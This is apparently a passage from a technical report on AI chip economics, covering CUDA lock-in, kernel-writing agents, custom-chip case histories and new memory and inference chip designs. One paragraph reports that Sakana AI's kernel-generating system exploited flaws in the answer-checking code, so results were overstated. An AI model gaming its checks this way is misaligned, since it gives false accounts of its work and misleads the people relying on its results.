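Switching from NVIDIA to other chips has become easier, partly because other chipmakers now support PyTorch properly. Google is making it run directly on TPUs, and Amazon has planned an open-source version for Trainium, called TorchNeuron. Compilers also now write some of the kernel code. Triton, a language from OpenAI, lets a programmer describe a kernel as operations on tiles, and its compiler manages the threads and shared memory for NVIDIA or AMD chips. XLA compiles one program for either a TPU or a GPU. Portable code isn't automatically fast, however, because the best tile size depends on the chip.

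AI agents could reduce the cost further, because they can write kernels, time them and try again without a specialist. In 2025, *KernelBench*, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues at Stanford, tested models on replacing 250 PyTorch programs with faster CUDA kernels. Given one attempt, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks. A month later, the evaluation group METR added some simple tooling, let the models try repeatedly and reported an average speedup of 1.8 times on the same benchmark.

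In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system produced CUDA kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Users soon found that one kernel advertised as 150 times faster ran about three times slower than the original. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited flaws in the code that checked the answers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best versions, produced better evidence in May 2025 because Google used the results. It found a better way to divide a matrix multiplication for TPUs, which made that kernel 23 percent faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a GPU kernel for attention, which human experts had already tuned, up to 32.5 percent faster.

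Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are best read as a lower bound, but they don't show who benefits. If agents cut the cost of a rewrite from $11 a line to $1.10, the company with a million lines of code breaks even at 92 chips instead of 917, and switching becomes worthwhile for thousands of smaller customers. But agents also make NVIDIA's kernels faster, and they have far more CUDA code to learn from than code for any other chip. *KernelBench* tested only CUDA. Somebody also has to check that each new kernel gives correct answers at every size and in every number format, a step Sakana AI got wrong.

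### Signs that the lock-in holds

Researchers have changed their choice of chips very little. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts papers that cite each company's chips and finds 242 for Cerebras, 52 for SambaNova and 40 for Graphcore, all far below NVIDIA's count. Papers on these chips often have an author who works for the chip's maker. Air Street is an investor, and citations lag behind use, but academic researchers are exactly the people the $11 rewrite should deter. Air Street concludes that start-up chips are not breaking CUDA's dominance and have instead settled into niches such as fast inference.

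Amazon and Alphabet also still use NVIDIA GPUs widely, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). They do so partly because their cloud customers bring CUDA code and expect to run it. NVIDIA is extending its software position with an agreement to buy Hugging Face, whose website and libraries most developers use to get open models.

The commitments by AI laboratories are the strongest evidence on the other side. Anthropic has secured up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI has committed to about two, starting in 2027 (Amazon (2026)). Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so five gigawatts would run about 3.6 million chips if each were rated at 700 watts, like an H100. The $510 million cost of design and software in the earlier example would then come to about $143 per chip. For these laboratories,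 which employ their own kernel engineers, leaving CUDA is an ordinary business expense.

### Shortages and export rules

Sales are a less reliable guide to what customers prefer when supply is short. In October Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That rate equals some 2.3 million accelerators a year, of all makes. When demand is this high, a customer who rents Trainium may have wanted a GPU and found none available, and NVIDIA can sell everything it makes without undercutting its competitors.

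The scarce inputs are HBM and advanced packaging, which mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs need both, so their makers compete with NVIDIA for the same few factories. The company that books the most capacity can sell the most chips, regardless of its software. NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal roughly 13 quarters of production at the present rate, though a company growing this fast will use them up sooner. Chips that keep their weights in SRAM, such as Groq's, do not need HBM, which may currently be a bigger advantage than their speed.

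Export rules also distort the sales evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. Chinese companies that buy from Huawei or Cambricon may do so because US or Chinese policy leaves them little choice, so their purchases are poor evidence of which chip is better. They still pay to rewrite software for those chips, however, and by Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning some of that software would stay on Chinese chips even if NVIDIA were free to sell in China again.

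## Case histories of special-purpose chips that won or lost

Under the cost model, a custom chip pays for itself if it saves enough per unit, sells in volume and arrives on time. Past attempts are a rough check on that model. Custom chips took over Bitcoin mining completely, but several well-funded attempts to displace CPUs or GPUs elsewhere were cancelled.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose shared record of payments grows by one block about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add the next block and collect new coins. To win, a miner must find a number that, placed in the block's header and put twice through a scrambling function named SHA-256, gives a result below a set threshold. The only known method is to guess, and each guess is called a hash. SHA-256 has 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and simple logic. Each round needs the result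 of the previous one, but the guesses are independent of one another, so a GPU can test many at once.

Bitcoin mining moved through four types of hardware, according to Taylor (2017). It started on CPUs in January 2009, and the first public GPU miner appeared in September 2010. In June 2011 hobbyists released mining designs for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The first custom chips were in use by early 2013. The table uses Taylor's figures except in two places. The CPU figure comes from *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013), and the last row is the maker's rating (Bitdeer, 2026).

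| Hardware | Year the type or model appeared | Watts per billion hashes per second | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| GPU (AMD Radeon HD 7970) | 2010 | 296 | 3.4 |
| FPGA board with four chips | 2011 | 45 | 22 |
| Custom chip, 130 nm (ASICMiner) | 2013 | 7.6 | 130 |
| Custom chip, 55 nm (BitFury) | 2013 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Custom chip, 16 nm (BitFury) | by 2017 | 0.07 | 14,000 |
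| Bitdeer's most efficient A4 machine | 2026 | 0.00945 | 106,000 |

The figures for older hardware are rough. *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022) gives 9,000 watts for a CPU, more than twice the figure in the table, and Courtois and his co-authors give 210 watts for a GPU. Taylor concludes that the 16-nanometre chips are 8,000 times as efficient as GPUs, but his numbers for the HD 7970 imply a ratio of about 4,200. The ranking is the same with any of these figures.

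ASICMiner's chip was about 40 times as efficient as the HD 7970 even though its manufacturing process was four or five generations older. The chip's pipeline has a separate circuit for each of the 128 rounds in a double hash. Each guess moves to the next circuit every clock cycle, so 128 guesses are in progress at once and one finishes every cycle. The FPGA boards already worked this way, and each of their chips made about 215 million guesses per second at 216 MHz. The pipeline fetches no instructions and reads nothing from outside memory. Rotating by a fixed number of bits needs almost no circuitry, because the designer only has to connect the wires in a different order.

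A double SHA-256 hash takes a few thousand operations. If the number is 3,000, the HD 7970 used about 100 picojoules on each one, while Horowitz's figure for a 32-bit integer addition is 0.1 picojoules, so nearly all the GPU's energy went on overhead. GPUs had the same problem with neural networks until tensor cores spread the overhead over 64 multiply-adds. GPU makers never added an equivalent circuit for SHA-256, so the custom chips kept their lead.

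Software was hardly an obstacle, because the core of the original mining program is a loop of a few lines and a mining chip needs only a block header and a starting number as input. The chips were also cheap to develop. Butterfly Labs, one of the first three makers, needed about $500,000 for the masks used to print a 65-nanometre chip, and took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 by selling shares online.

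Mining hardware also loses its value unusually fast. The network pays out a fixed number of coins per day and divides them according to each miner's share of the hashes, so every new machine reduces everyone else's income. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the HD 7970 used $1.42 of electricity per day for each billion hashes per second, and ASICMiner's chip used 4 cents. Once the daily payout for that hash rate fell below $1.42, the GPU lost money even if its owner had got it for free. Taylor calculates that a machine earned more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months. Neural networks have no such rule, so an old GPU's answers are just as useful after a competitor buys a faster chip.

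Most companies that made mining chips didn't do well out of the switch. In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) counted more than 27 different mining chips in three years. Butterfly Labs' chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, and the company took nearly a year to clear its orders. HashFast and CoinTerra released 28-nanometre chips a few months after BitFury's better 55-nanometre one, and both went out of business.

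Bitcoin mining chips improved more slowly once the obvious gains were gone. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) found that the efficiency of the best hardware had doubled about every ten months. Between BitFury's 16-nanometre chip and Bitdeer's 2026 machine, efficiency rose 7.4 times in almost nine years, doubling about every three years. This record is much closer to the "accelerator wall" than NVIDIA's is, presumably because designers can improve little in a SHA-256 pipeline except voltage and manufacturing.

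Bitcoin still uses the SHA-256 hash function partly because of the custom chips built to compute it. In May 2013 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky proposed replacing the function. Courtois and colleagues warned that people who had invested in custom chips might flatly reject any change.

### Coins that need memory

Other currencies used functions designed to require memory. They allow a fairly clean comparison because the buyers and the purpose are the same, and the main difference is the amount of data each guess must read.

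Litecoin mining uses the scrypt function, which fills 128 KB with scrambled data and then reads it back in an unpredictable order. *Scrypt Mining with ASICs* (2022) estimates that its proposed chip design would make 10 million guesses per second on 300 watts. An AMD R9 290X GPU makes 804,000 on about the same power, so the design would be about 12 times as efficient. Commercial chips did far better. Bitmain rated its 2017 Antminer L3+ at 504 million guesses per second on 800 watts, about 235 times the efficiency of the older R9 290X. Scrypt delayed custom chips but didn't prevent them, because 128 KB is small enough to fit in SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits.

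Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was much harder to design a special-purpose chip for. For each guess, its mining function, Ethash, made 64 reads of 128 bytes at unpredictable places in a table that started at about 1 GB in 2015 and grew to about 5 GB. No affordable chip could hold that table in SRAM, so each guess had to fetch 8,192 bytes from external memory, and memory bandwidth alone set the speed. NVIDIA's RTX 3080 gaming card has a memory bandwidth of 760 gigabytes per second, which allows 93 million guesses per second. Miners got around 100 million by running the memory faster than its rating. A custom chip needed the same kind of memory as a GPU, so its designers could save only on the rest of the card.

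Bitmain's first Ethereum mining machine, in 2018, was rated at 180 million guesses per second on 800 watts, hardly more efficient than a well-tuned gaming card. Its E9 of 2022 was about three times as efficient as an RTX 3080. Ethereum then ended mining on 15 September 2022, when it switched to a system in which people who deposit coins approve the blocks. GPU owners could still sell their cards to gamers, but the Ethereum machines could mine only a few small currencies.

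### Anton

Anton is a series of supercomputers built for one scientific job, molecular dynamics, the simulation of how proteins and other molecules move. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory funded by the hedge-fund founder David Shaw, has built three generations since 2008. The program calculates the forces on every atom and how the atoms move over the next few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), then repeats. Simulating an interesting event can take billions of steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

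The third machine, Anton 3, has up to 512 chips. *Anton 3* (Shaw, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that it simulates a million atoms at more than 100 microseconds of molecular time per day. If each step covers 2.5 femtoseconds, that is 40 billion steps a day, or one every 2.2 microseconds. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (Shim, Greskamp and colleagues, 2022) reports that a message over InfiniBand takes around 1 microsecond. On GPUs linked by InfiniBand, two messages in a row would take up nearly the whole step, however fast the GPUs were. A message between neighbouring Anton 3 chips takes about 55 nanoseconds.

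Most of the arithmetic computes forces between pairs of atoms within a cutoff distance. Each of Anton 3's 528 force modules has one large circuit for close pairs and three small ones for distant pairs. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021) justify this split in *The Anton 3 ASIC* by noting that the number of neighbours grows with the cube of the distance while the force weakens. If atoms are spread evenly, three quarters of the pairs are farther apart than 63 percent of the cutoff, and the small circuits can handle those at lower precision. The chip also needs little outside memory, because its 66 MB of shared SRAM serves up to 110,000 atoms, at about 600 bytes per atom.

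The Next Platform quotes the laboratory's Adam Butts as saying that one Anton 3 chip is about 20 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100, a GPU of the same year, on the laboratory's own simulation program. Butts also said that 64 chips could simulate milliseconds of motion for 100,000 atoms in a working week. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (De Alwis, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent speed of 687 nanoseconds per day for 82,000 atoms on ordinary hardware. At that speed, simulating one millisecond would take four years.

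Despite this lead, the laboratory has never sold Anton commercially. In 2021 The Next Platform knew of only one machine outside the laboratory, an Anton 2 at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, where a 64-chip Anton 3 replaced it in 2025. Academic researchers use the Anton 3 for free, and the US National Institutes of Health is paying $3.15 million over five years to run it (Carnegie Mellon University's *$3.15M from NIH To Fund Operation of Third-Generation Anton Supercomputer*). For the period after April 2026, researchers asked for 483 days of machine time and about 330 were available, according to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026). The machine is clearly in demand, but no one has tested whether enough customers would pay for the design.

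The work Anton was built for is also changing. Its force modules calculate simple formulas with fixed parameters. Chemists are starting to replace those formulas with neural networks, which come closer to the accuracy of quantum calculations, and De Alwis and colleagues write that none of the specialised machines for molecular dynamics addresses these networks. GPUs handle the networks' matrix products well but not the search for each atom's neighbours, which reads memory irregularly. Cerebras, whose wafer was not designed for chemistry, has claimed to beat a 512-chip Anton 3 by 20 percent on 7 percent of the power (DevX). Its test simulated materials, and the company still described biological molecules as a future extension.

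### Neural-network chips of the 1990s

Several companies sold neural-network chips around 1990. Intel's ETANN multiplied with analogue currents. The CNAPS chip from Adaptive Solutions had 64 small processors that together did up to 1.6 billion 8-bit multiply-adds per second. Siemens built a computer called SYNAPSE-1 around systolic arrays. CNAPS and SYNAPSE-1 broadly resembled today's accelerators.

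Hooker blames the lack of a consumer market that could pay for new generations, and the history of CPUs supports her explanation. In 1997 Intel added MMX instructions to its ordinary processors, including one that multiplies four pairs of 16-bit numbers at once. A 300 MHz Pentium II could therefore do up to 1.2 billion 16-bit multiplications per second, close to the CNAPS figure and at higher precision. Within about six years, CNAPS had lost most of its advantage to a processor that people were buying anyway. Its users also had little to run on it, since there were few useful networks at the time and they were small.

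### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

Intel tried to beat GPUs with a more general chip. Larrabee, which its engineers described in 2008, was a graphics processor made of many small cores of the x86 type used in ordinary PCs. Each core had a vector unit that handled sixteen 32-bit numbers at a time. Software did most of the work that GPUs leave to fixed graphics circuits. In December 2009 Intel cancelled the consumer version and said the chip and its software were behind schedule. Tom Forsyth, who worked on Larrabee, argued in a 2016 essay that it was not a failure, because its main purpose had always been scientific computing, where the design remained in use.

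That later product was Xeon Phi, which Intel launched in 2012 and marketed as able to run existing x86 programs without a move to CUDA. China's Tianhe-2, the top system in the TOP500 from June 2013 to November 2015, got most of its speed from 48,000 of these chips. But a program that didn't use the vector units could reach at most a sixteenth of the chip's FP32 peak, and the cores were slow. To make programs run fast, programmers had to split the work into many threads and vectors, which is most of the effort of moving to a GPU.

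Neural networks widened the gap between Intel's Xeon Phi and GPUs. The 2016 Xeon Phi had a peak of about 7 trillion FP32 operations per second, while the tensor cores in NVIDIA's V100 reached more than 110 trillion in FP16 a year later. In November 2017 Intel cancelled the next Xeon Phi and said it would replace it with a new design for the largest supercomputers. The Aurora supercomputer, which was to have used the cancelled chip, runs on Intel GPUs instead.

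### Nervana and Graphcore

Jouppi and colleagues describe a rush to develop machine-learning chips after Google revealed its first TPU in May 2016. Intel bought the start-up Nervana within four months, and investors put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups over 18 months. Nervana's training chip had HBM, matrix units, BF16 arithmetic and its own links between chips, which are four of the six features that Google's engineers consider decisive. It did not reach the market until November 2019. Intel bought Habana, another maker of training chips, that December and stopped work on Nervana's chip in early 2020, citing advice from customers.

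Habana's Gaudi chips then struggled too. In October 2024 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said Gaudi would miss its $500 million sales target for the year, and blamed a change of product generation and software that was not easy enough to use. Intel had the factories, the money and a reasonable design, so timing and software are the more likely explanations in both cases.

Graphcore was right to expect matrix multiplication to be important, but it struggled partly because neural networks outgrew its chips' memory. The company, founded in 2016, spread about 900 MB of SRAM among its processor's 1,472 cores. That was ample for networks of the day such as the image classifier ResNet-50, whose roughly 26 million weights take up 51 MB in FP16. But OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. In FP16 they take up 350 GB, so the weights alone would fill the SRAM of about 390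 Graphcore chips.

Graphcore reported revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million for 2022, and warned that it needed new funding to continue. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million that investors had put in. Possible explanations for the failure include the loss of Microsoft, an early customer, and the strength of CUDA.

### Where neural networks fit

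The table sorts the cases by the conditions that seem to matter.

| Case | Is the function stable? | Memory need | Volume | Software burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Yes | Almost none | Very large | Almost none | Custom chips replaced GPUs |
| Litecoin | Yes | 128 KB per guess | Large | Almost none | Custom chips replaced GPUs |
| Ethereum | Yes, until 2022 | 1 to 5 GB | Very large | Small | GPUs stayed competitive |
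| Anton | Mostly, now changing | Small | A few machines | One laboratory's programs | Far faster, never sold |
| 1990s neural-network chips | No | Small | Tiny | Large | CPUs caught up |
| Larrabee and Xeon Phi | Many functions | Large | Moderate | Large for full speed | Cancelled |
| Nervana | Matrix products only | Large | Tiny | Large | Cancelled |
| Graphcore | Matrix products only | Outgrew the chip | Tiny | Large | Sold |
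| Neural networks today | Matrix products only | Gigabytes to terabytes | Very large | Large, but affordable for the biggest owners | GPUs and custom chips share the work |

Neural networks resemble Bitcoin mining in volume, but they need a lot of memory, as Ethereum mining did. The maker of a custom chip has to buy much the same memory as a GPU maker, so a severalfold gain is possible but a thousandfold one is very unlikely. Enough of the work stays the same across network types that Google's TPU has survived several changes of type, but GPUs now have circuits for that work too.

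Researchers have tried to extend the lessons of Bitcoin chips to neural networks, with mixed results. In 2016 Magaki and colleagues designed data centres of custom chips for Bitcoin, Litecoin, video conversion and convolutional networks, and calculated that they would cost 100 to 1,000 times less to own and run than CPUs and GPUs. They were right that large companies would build their own neural-network chips, but the cost advantage didn't stay that large, because NVIDIA added its matrix instruction in 2017.

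The Bitcoin case shows that a custom chip can drive GPUs out of a market within a few years, and the Graphcore case shows that a stable function isn't enough to save a custom chip. We can't tell from either case how common these outcomes are. Even if each of the four conditions has only two levels, there are 16 combinations, and the table covers at most half of them, mostly with a single case. Whoever fills in the table already knows which chips won, and may be tempted to call a function stable because its chip succeeded. Three of the failures, Larrabee, Xeon Phi and Nervana, belonged to Intel and may reflect that company's management more than chip design. The sample is also tiny, since Jouppi and colleagues count more than 100 start-ups in neural-network hardware alone.

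## Design studies for digital successors

Graphcore's chips ran out of memory when language models grew, and Ma and Patterson think GPUs and TPUs are heading for similar trouble with inference. In their January 2026 article, they describe the standard design as a die of the largest printable size, packed with arithmetic units and surrounded by HBM, and call it a mismatch for decode. Five of the six trends they expect to shape inference, including longer contexts and mixture-of-experts models, require more memory. The sixth, which requires more arithmetic, is diffusion, in which a model refines a whole output at once instead of writing it token by token. If diffusion became the main way to generate text, much of their argument would no longer apply.

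They recommend four lines of research: stacked flash, processing near memory, memory stacked on logic, and faster links. Both work at Google, which sells inference chips. Their figures are rough estimates, and they did not simulate any of the designs.

### Flash stacked like HBM

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is dense and cheap, but a flash card delivers only about 4 gigabytes per second. SanDisk proposed stacking flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM, so that many dies supply data at once, and SK Hynix later joined the work. Ma and Patterson compare one such stack of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) with one of HBM4:

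| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power (watts) | under 80 | 40 |
| Delay before data arrive | microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |
| Tolerance for repeated writing | low | high |

A trillion one-byte weights would fill 21 HBM4 stacks but only two HBF stacks, which would have a tenth of the bandwidth. Reading a full HBF stack takes 0.31 seconds, so a model that used all those weights for every token could produce at most about three tokens per second for one user. HBF is better suited to mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights per token, and at one byte per weight, two HBF stacks could supply them fast enough for about 60 tokens per second.

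The slow reads are manageable for weights, because it is clear in advance which ones the program will need. With a delay of 5 microseconds, the chip would have to keep about 2,000 reads in progress to use the full bandwidth. Scattered reads are a worse problem, because a program that needs only 32 bytes still has to fetch 4,096, which wastes more than 99 percent of the bandwidth.

Flash wears out with repeated writing, which makes it unsuitable for key-value caches. Suppose a flash cell survives 3,000 rewrites, and users of Llama 3 70B add 5,000 tokens of context per second to one stack. At 163,840 bytes per token, they would fill the stack every ten minutes and wear it out in about three weeks. Ma and Patterson would therefore keep the caches in HBM and use HBF for weights and for reference material that rarely changes, such as a company's code. HBF would also ease demand for HBM, which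 Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, expect to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

### Arithmetic closer to the memory

Engineers can also shorten the distance data travels between memory and multipliers. Processing in memory puts small processors on the DRAM die, next to the banks that hold the data. Samsung and SK Hynix have both presented such chips. Processing near memory puts the processor on a separate die close by.

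| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt (standard memory = 1) | 5 to 10 | 2 to 5 |
| Data each processor can work on | 32 to 64 MB | 16 to 32 GB |
| Manufacturing process for the logic | DRAM process, slower and less efficient | Ordinary logic process |
| Memory density | Lower, because logic takes up space | Unchanged |

Processing in memory has more bandwidth than processing near memory, but Ma and Patterson prefer the latter for data centres because it is easier to program. One feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 70B takes up 235 MB, so with processing in memory a programmer would have to split it into four to eight pieces, one per bank, and then combine the partial results. The whole model would need more than a thousand banks. In their experience, hardware advantages are irrelevant if programmers can't use them. They think processing in memory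 could still work in phones, which run much smaller models for one user.

Patel and Singh are more optimistic and call processing in memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since their survey treats the two approaches together, and Ma and Patterson complain that recent papers often fail to distinguish them.

Stacking memory directly on logic is one form of processing near memory. HBM connects along the edges of the processor die, while a processor die underneath the memory can connect across its whole face. With one connection every tenth of a millimetre, a die of 25 by 32 millimetres has room for 1,140 connections in a single row around its edges and 80,000 across its face.

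The simpler version puts the arithmetic in the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack. This leaves the bandwidth unchanged but uses a half to a third of the power, because the data travel a shorter distance. Custom stacks with denser connections could also raise the bandwidth.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking, because a stack has less surface to cool than the same dies laid side by side, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, which decode can tolerate because it does little arithmetic per byte. John Hennessy's Stanford slides list two more problems, the density of the connections and the yield (the share of finished stacks that work).

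### Decode with ten times the bandwidth

If one of these methods gave the H100 ten times its present bandwidth, or 33.5 terabytes per second, and changed nothing else, the corner of its roofline would drop from 591 operations per byte to 59. The table reworks the earlier decode example, with Llama 3 70B at one byte per number and 4,096 tokens of context per user.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second per H100 today | With ten times the bandwidth | New limit |
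|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 470 | Bandwidth |
| 14 | 590 | 5,900 | Bandwidth |
| 64 | 1,900 | 13,000 | Arithmetic |
| 256 | 3,500 | 13,000 | Arithmetic |

Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 38 users, but one H100 has enough memory for only 14, so memory capacity is the limit. Serving that many users would take 95 GB instead of 80.

With long contexts, the multipliers would still be idle more than half the time. At 131,072 tokens per user, the highest utilization any batch could reach would rise from 4 percent of peak to 38 percent.

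Power may become the limit sooner. Moving 33.5 terabytes per second at HBM4's 24 picojoules per byte would take about 820 watts, more than the H100's entire power rating. Doing the arithmetic in the base die would cut that to between 270 and 410 watts. A tenfold gain is also at the top of Ma and Patterson's range for processing in memory, which they favor less, and twice the top of their range for processing near memory.

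### Faster links between chips

If eight such GPUs shared every layer of the model, one user could in theory get about 3,800 tokens per second, or one every 264 microseconds. The GPUs would have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If each exchange took one microsecond, the time per token would rise to 424 microseconds and the speed would fall to about 2,400 tokens per second. With today's bandwidth, the same 160 microseconds would slow generation by only 6 percent.

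Wider links would hardly help, because the messages are small. For one user, a layer's output in a 16-bit format is 16 KB, which crosses a 450-gigabyte-per-second link in 36 nanoseconds. The rest of the microsecond is delay in switches, network circuits and memory.

To cut that delay, Ma and Patterson suggest network layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. Google's TPU 8i, announced three months later, has a similar layout and an engine for adding up results. Ma and Patterson also suggest that a chip could carry on with made-up data or the previous result instead of waiting for a late message, if the model's answers stayed good enough, which would need careful testing.

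Optical links send data as light through glass fibre. At the highest speeds, copper loses the signal within a few metres, so the fastest copper links stay within about a rack. Both kinds of signal take roughly five nanoseconds per metre, but optical links can cut delay by letting designers connect distant chips directly and skip some hops.

Optical links use energy to turn electrical signals into light and back. The newsletter Turing Post lists 3.6 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, and at that rate every picojoule used per bit adds 29 watts. Google's TPU pods already use optical switches. A newer design puts the optical parts in the same package as the chip, so the electrical signal travels only millimetres.

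### Chips for Transformers only

Other companies are trying to make the chip itself more specialized. In a 2024 post, the start-up Etched said it had built the transformer architecture into the hardware of a chip named Sohu. The company acknowledged that Sohu could not run convolutional networks, LSTMs, the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

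A transformer repeats the same steps in the same order, so a designer can give each step its own circuit and leave out hardware for anything else. But GPUs spend only about a tenth of their energy on instructions, so most of the gain from such a chip would have to come from fitting in more multipliers or running them at a lower voltage. Neither change would provide the memory bandwidth that decode needs.

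Etched claimed that its Sohu chip could generate more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B and was an order of magnitude faster and cheaper than NVIDIA's B200. That rate would take 70,000 trillion operations per second, equal to the peak FP8 throughput of 14 B200s, so the figure is probably for a server with several chips.

Etched said in June 2026 that the first version of its chip had worked, according to Converge Digest (2026). That is an achievement, since first versions rarely go into production (SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*). Sequoia, an investor in Etched, says in *Partnering with Etched* that the team had a cluster running models within 40 days.

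The research firm Sacra reported over the summer that Etched's first racks were shipping. 0dev's *AI Chip Startup Etched Reaches $21B Valuation, Ships First Racks*, an anonymous news summary, says they went to Jane Street, the company's lead investor. Etched has signed contracts worth more than $1 billion, but as of July it had not named its customers or released any outside benchmarks (eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026)).

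Sacra's list of models tested on the chip includes Mamba, which is not a transformer, so the product is probably more flexible than the 2024 post implied. That would make it a safer purchase but a less extreme test of specialisation.

### A systolic array that splits

MatX, another start-up, is keeping its chip programmable. Turing Post describes its design as a large systolic array that can divide into smaller ones, with SRAM for speed and HBM for long contexts. Dividing the array helps with matrices that don't fit it evenly. The 600 by 600 matrix from Google's TPU model needs four 512-wide tiles and fills only 34 percent of their cells. With 128-wide tiles, it needs 25 and fills 88 percent. But each number fetched then serves 128 cells instead of 512, so the chip spends more energy on fetching.

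MatX aims to be ten times better than NVIDIA's GPUs at both training and inference. It raised $500 million in February 2026 and plans to ship from 2027. Sacra's *Etched Production Lead Over MatX* notes that MatX had not yet sent a design to the factory, so no measurements support the tenfold target.

### Models wired into silicon

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, takes specialization furthest by making a chip that can run only one model. The weights are part of the wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. The Next Platform reports that one transistor both stores four bits of a weight and does the multiplication. SRAM on the same chip holds the key-value cache and small sets of corrections to the weights, which let a customer fine-tune the model without a new chip.

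Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B and has 53 billion transistors. Storing eight billion 3-bit weights in ordinary SRAM, at six transistors per bit, would take 144 billion transistors, not counting those needed for arithmetic.

Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company's HC1 chip runs at 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens per second on the same model and Groq at about 600. Taalas measured HC1's speed itself, but it also opened a public demonstration, and The Kaitchup's writer tried the chip and called the speed real.

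In a roofline analysis, memory bandwidth would keep an H100 from matching HC1's 17,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the language model needs 272 trillion operations per second, only 14 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak, but reading its three-bit weights from memory would take 51 terabytes per second, 15 times the H100's bandwidth.

HC1's lead over GPUs shrinks when a GPU serves many users. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) repeats Taalas's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200, which implies about 230 tokens per second for the GPU. By the roofline, an H100 with 64 users could produce up to 8,500 tokens per second in total on this model. If HC1 serves one user at a time, its total output is about twice that ceiling. Real GPUs fall short of the ceiling, and Taalas also claims that HC1 uses a tenth of the power, so HC1 may still be far cheaper per token.

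HC1's answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's, as Bajic admits. The chip stores its weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. The second generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

### How long a wired model has to last

A full set of masks for printing an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and a new version adds months (SemiAnalysis). Taalas avoids most of that cost and delay by changing only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers for each model. Bajic says the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months.

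HC1 doesn't demonstrate that pace. Its model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so the model was 19 months old when the chip came out. Taalas was still developing its technology for much of that time, and its product page calls HC1 a "technology demonstrator".

Whether two months is fast enough depends on how long customers keep a model. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts five years, or $500 per month. Bajic says his system costs one-twentieth as much to build. If so, a wired chip that does the same work would cost $1,500 and break even after three months of use, so customers would have to keep the model for at least five months after its release. If the chip instead costs one-fifth as much as the GPU, it would have to run for a year, and customers would have to keep the model for 14 months. Electricity savings would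 shorten both periods, while testing and installation would lengthen them.

Bajic told EE Times that the idea depends on customers committing to a model for a year, and that many won't. Llama 3.1 8B was still a standard test model 21 months after its release, so small open models can last, but the leading models change much faster.

They are also much bigger. HC1 holds eight billion weights, and HC2 should hold about 20 billion. Bajic estimated that a model the size of DeepSeek R1 would take 30 different chips, each with its own pair of masks. Upgrading the model would mean replacing all 30.

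### The case for GPUs absorbing the ideas

GPU makers can adopt many of these designs, as they did with matrix units. The table gives the furthest stage each idea has reached and how a GPU system could use it.

| Idea | Furthest stage | Use in a GPU system |
|---|---|---|
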